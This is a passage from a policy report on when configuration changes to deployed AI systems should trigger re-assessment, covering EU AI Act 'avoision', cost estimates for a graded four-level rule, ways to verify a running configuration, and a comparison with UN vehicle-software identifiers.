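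Reviews at **fixed intervals** can catch a supplier's unannounced change or a long series of small ones, but only late. If harmful changes are spread evenly over a six-month review cycle, they run for an average of three months before the next review.

**Incidents** reveal mistakes that every earlier check missed, but rare failures are weak evidence that a change made the system worse. Suppose a system handles 100,000 requests a month with one serious failure a month on average, and a change doubles that rate. The operator should then expect two failures a month, but about one month in four would have had two or more even without the change, so one such month could easily be chance. Some harms may also never be counted as incidents, since a job applicant wrongly rejected because of a new cut-off will probably never find out why.

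### Why a rule should cover configuration

Changing an AI system's settings can alter its behaviour as much as changing its weights can, and that behaviour affects the people who use the system or are assessed with it. A re-assessment rule that doesn't cover settings therefore leaves out part of the risk to them.

It also gives companies a reason to reach the same result by another route. Yew and colleagues use "avoision" for profitable conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of their examples, a deployer of a high-risk system wants to avoid becoming its provider under the EU AI Act. It might choose "prompt-tuning" over fine-tuning and argue that the modification is not substantial. (Engineers often use "prompt-tuning" for a method that trains a string of numbers, but Yew and colleagues mean ordinary written prompts.) Changing the prompts could have the same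 effect as fine-tuning on the people the system assesses.

The savings could be large. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and adds as much as 17% to development costs. These figures are for first-time compliance, which is roughly what a deployer faces when it becomes a provider. Yew and colleagues also describe a precedent from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the rules.

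The argument about prompts is a prediction, because Yew and colleagues did not observe any company doing this and the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The deployer's legal position is also weaker than it sounds. The Act's test for substantial modification does not depend on training, so the deployer would have to exploit the vagueness of "affects" in that test. If the rule depended on the weights, a new prompt would be exempt whatever it did.

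Steering companies towards prompts rather than fine-tuning has some advantages. An auditor can read a prompt, and an operator can undo one in minutes. Research that Ansari cites has shown that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training. A lawmaker could reasonably favour prompts for these reasons, but a lighter test would be better than an exemption, because under an exemption nobody would check what the new prompt does.

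### Objections and replies

Most configuration changes need only a log entry or a short automatic test. This is the reply to the most obvious objection, that configurations change too often. CERRE calls frequent updating "intrinsic to how AI systems are built and maintained", and no company could repeat a conformity assessment every few days. But the approach works only if someone sorts the changes correctly and the tests are good enough. Anthropic's first tests of its word limit, for example, were inadequate.

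Delay can also be dangerous. If attackers discover a phrasing that gets past a chatbot's filter, and the rule requires a 20-day assessment before the operator may change the filter, the chatbot would remain vulnerable during the assessment. A fast route would solve this by letting the operator immediately release a change that only tightens a safeguard, test it within ten working days, and keep the old version ready in case the test fails.

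The fast route works less well when a tighter safeguard also causes harm. Suppose the chatbot receives a million legitimate health questions a day, and the new filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, up from 0.5%. Another 15,000 questions a day go unanswered, some of them perhaps about overdoses, for a total of 210,000 over the two weeks before the test is due. The operator should therefore count refusals from the first day, and the route should exclude any change that also adds a tool or raises a budget. Even then, a company that wants to skip a test has a reason to describe an ordinary change as a safety fix.

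Noise will also cause some harmless changes to fail the non-inferiority test described earlier. Each has an 80% chance of passing, so an operator who tests 50 harmless changes should expect ten to fail. A 95% chance would reduce this to two or three, but it takes 75% more prompts, or about 1,080 instead of 620 in the earlier example with paired prompts. The operator can run the larger test for common errors, but no practical sample is large enough for rare and severe failures. For those, the operator has to rely on an argument, for instance that the change leaves the relevant safeguard untouched.

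CERRE also warns that if the EU reads "substantial modification" too broadly, companies may avoid improving their systems for fear of new obligations. It offers no data on how often this happens, but the reasoning is sound. If a full re-assessment takes 300 hours at €80 an hour, a company loses money on any improvement worth less than €24,000 to it, even if users would gain more than that. Releasing several changes together spreads the cost but makes it harder to find which one caused a problem. Anthropic had this difficulty when three overlapping changes affected Claude Code within six weeks. Planning changes in advance helps with numerical settings, but much less with improvements that nobody had thought of at the time of the assessment.

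### A year of 200 changes

The cost of a rule depends mostly on how many full re-assessments it requires. No public figures on this appear to exist, so the following example is entirely hypothetical. It compares a rule that re-assesses every change with a graded rule that matches the work to the risk. The assumptions are:

- A company makes 200 configuration changes a year to one system, spread evenly over 250 working days.
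- Sorting and recording a change takes half an hour.
- A limited test takes 12 staff hours and two working days, with software grading most of the answers.
- A wider test with an updated risk report takes 60 hours and ten working days.
- A full re-assessment takes 300 hours and 20 working days, however many changes it covers.
- Under the graded rule, 140 changes need only a record, 48 a limited test, ten a wider test with a new report, and two a full re-assessment.
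- The graded rule also includes a quarterly comparison with the assessed configuration, which takes 165 hours a year.
- One employee works 1,600 hours a year.

Under the strict rule, the company spends 200 × 300 hours on re-assessments and 100 on records, a total of 60,100 hours. Under the graded rule, it spends 100 + (48 × 12) + (10 × 60) + (2 × 300) + 165 = 2,041 hours. The table also includes a company that follows the strict rule but releases its changes in monthly batches.

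| | Every change re-assessed | Monthly batches re-assessed | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-assessments | 200 | 12 | 2 |
| Staff hours | 60,100 | 3,700 | 2,041 |
| Full-time employees | 38 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average wait for a change | 20 working days | About 30 working days | About 1 working day |

Re-assessing each change separately is hardly possible. At any time, 16 re-assessments would be under way, so by the time the company finished one, it would have released about 16 other changes that the re-assessment didn't cover. Companies would almost certainly re-assess changes in batches instead, so the fairer comparison is between the second and third columns. In that comparison, the graded rule saves less than half of the hours, and its main advantage is speed.

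The estimated hours for the graded rule are sensitive to the assumptions. If people had to grade every answer in the limited tests, at two minutes per answer and with 620 prompts run on both versions, the total would roughly double. If 20 changes needed a full re-assessment and only 30 a limited test, the total would rise to about 7,200 hours, almost twice the hours needed for the monthly batches.

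Releasing changes faster can also let harmful ones through. If five of the 140 changes that the company only recorded were harmful, they would run for six or seven weeks on average before the next quarterly comparison, which might miss them too. A full re-assessment would probably have caught some of them before release.

### Whether an authority could verify a configuration

Most of these triggers depend on the operator truthfully declaring which settings it runs. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the point of use, relying mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fifteen are based on technology already in commercial production, two could be ready within two or three years, two need more research, and one is speculative. The ratings measure whether the technology is available, and Ansari assesses separately whether it would withstand cheating. A second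 rater checked seven of the 20 and gave five the same rating.

The methods do much worse when the deployer, the company or government running the model, is the one trying to deceive. Nine of the 20 are adequate against a deployer with few resources, and two are adequate against a deployer with moderate resources. None is adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer, though three are partly effective. Most of the methods depend on a platform's records and limits, and a state can avoid the platform by running the model on its own servers.

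The first two figures matter more for ordinary regulation, which deals with companies, such as a seller of recruitment software, rather than states. An authority could ask such a company for different evidence about each setting. The table draws on Ansari's descriptions, but the entries on prompts and filters, and some of the weaknesses, are inferences.

| Setting | Evidence an authority could request | Main weakness |
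|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | A signed statement from a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that attests which code it runs | The main providers do not yet offer it for their model services |
| System prompt | A log protected by digests | It proves what the company recorded, which may differ from what it ran |
| Reasoning budget | Usage records, which often count reasoning tokens separately | The company produces the records itself |
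| Tools | Signed records of tool calls | Only two of the four providers sign them, and outsiders cannot verify the signatures |
| Filter | Test prompts sent through the live service | The company could recognize the test prompts |

Even the strongest of these, the enclave, covers only the requests that pass through it, so a company could attest one server honestly and send some of its customers to another. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, but for the largest models they require too much computation to be practical.

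An authority may not need proof of this kind. If it can inspect records, interview staff and fine a company for false statements, a precise declaration is useful even without a technical guarantee. The threat of a fine would deter most companies from lying, though probably not one that expects never to be inspected.

### Software identifiers in cars

Carmakers face a similar problem, because they now change a car's software after an authority has approved the model. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations commission that oversees international vehicle rules, ties software to approvals with an identifier called an RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of the regulation used for the approval, so steering software, which falls under Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. If a software change requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must also change the identifier.

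Before releasing each update, the manufacturer has to check whether the approval file needs new entries, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether a change to the car's functions affects the approval. The test-results check is very close to the workable reading of "affects" in the EU AI Act. The manufacturer also records whether it sought approval, the purpose of the update, the systems the update may affect, and that the update passed its tests.

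The scheme combines several triggers. An authority certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the certificate lasts for at most three years, according to Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering firm. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the response also depends on the kind of amendment. An amendment counts as an "extension" of the approval if, for example, the authority needs further tests to confirm that the vehicle still complies. Lesser amendments only require updated documents.

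Cars differ from AI mainly in who can read the software version. A car carries its software with it, and Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, explains that authorities can check at a periodic inspection whether that software is authorized. If the identifier is not stored in the car, an inspector must be able to read the software version through a standard port. A hosted AI model runs on the company's own servers, so its identifier would be whatever the company programmed the service to report.

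An identifier would still be useful for AI. If a service returned one with each answer, a customer could see at once that the supplier had changed the configuration, and a supplier that kept the old identifier after a change would be making a false statement. But in February 2026, the carmakers' international association, OICA, questioned the value of adding identifier provisions to every UN vehicle regulation and warned of circular references, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026).

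### A graded rule

One option is a rule with four levels, one for each of the four responses described in the first section. It would add to existing law without replacing any of it.

| Level | When it applies | What the operator does before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The new setting is inside a range that the assessors tested, or restores the assessed configuration | Log the change |
| 2. Limited test | The setting is outside that range, but the change adds no tool, is unlikely to add dangerous capability and weakens no safeguard | Rerun the tests it could affect and compare the results with the assessed configuration |
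| 3. Test and new report | The change adds a tool, could add dangerous capability or weakens a safeguard | Run wider tests at the highest available settings and update the reasons for accepting the risk |
| 4. Full re-assessment | The system's purpose changes, or work at a lower level shows that the old justification has failed | Repeat the original assessment or submission |

The rule uses all five triggers. The kind of change and the tested range set the starting level. Test results can raise the level but never lower it. After a serious incident, the operator treats the change that probably caused it as at least level 3. The operator also compares the running system with the assessed configuration each quarter. This check is a version of the periodic backstop that CERRE suggests. If the operator is unsure which of two levels applies, it uses the higher one. It assesses simultaneous changes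 together. Changes that only tighten a safeguard take the fast route.

None of the sample changes starts at level 1, because each moves a setting to a value that the original assessment did not cover.

| Sample change | Starting level | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt rewritten | 2 | The old prompt contained a safeguard or the criteria for a decision |
| Sampling setting or threshold altered | 2 | Declared error rates no longer hold, or the threshold belongs to a safety filter |
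| Lower precision | 2 | Refusals weaken, or one group of people gets worse results |
| Reasoning budget raised tenfold | 3 for long tasks such as coding or hacking, otherwise 2 | The model reaches a danger threshold |
| Web or code tool added | 3 | The system can now act without human approval, or the law requires a new assessment |
| Output filter loosened | 3 | The filter was the main reason for accepting the risk |

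The placement of the larger reasoning budget and the new tool is similar to Measure 7.6 of the EU Code of Practice, which names both as possible grounds for updating a Model Report. Existing law is stricter for some systems. For example, adding web search to a CV ranker would go straight to level 4 because it would almost certainly be a substantial modification under the EU AI Act.

The most serious objection is that operators would grade their own changes. Yew and colleagues see the same weakness in the AI Act's reliance on self-assessment and suggest that independent third parties should carry out risk assessments. An auditor could check a random sample of the log. If a company has graded 20 of its 200 changes too low, an auditor who draws 20 changes has an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the company has graded only one change too low, the chance of finding it is 10%,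 even if that change is the dangerous one. Auditors would therefore need to look first at changes to tools and filters, and to treat a long run of level 1 entries with some suspicion.

Companies could also manipulate the range. A provider might test a very wide range at only a few points, so that almost everything it does later counts as level 1. Or it might test a very narrow range, so that its customers have to pay for any change. Yew and colleagues predict similar behavior with a system's stated purpose, which a provider has reason to define narrowly so that responsibility passes to whoever uses the system differently. The rule would need to set a minimum density of test points across the range, but nobody has yet worked out what that should be for settings that interact.

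A simpler rule would be more predictable. A company can calculate whether it has used a third of a model's original training compute, but two honest engineers could disagree about whether a change "could add dangerous capability". Using the higher level in unclear cases settles such disputes but leads to some unnecessary tests. The expense is modest for a large company but could be prohibitive for a firm with three engineers, which might leave its system unchanged as a result.

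The rule also works poorly for an operator that rents its model, because the operator can grade only the changes it knows about. It may not log a supplier's unannounced change until the next quarterly comparison.
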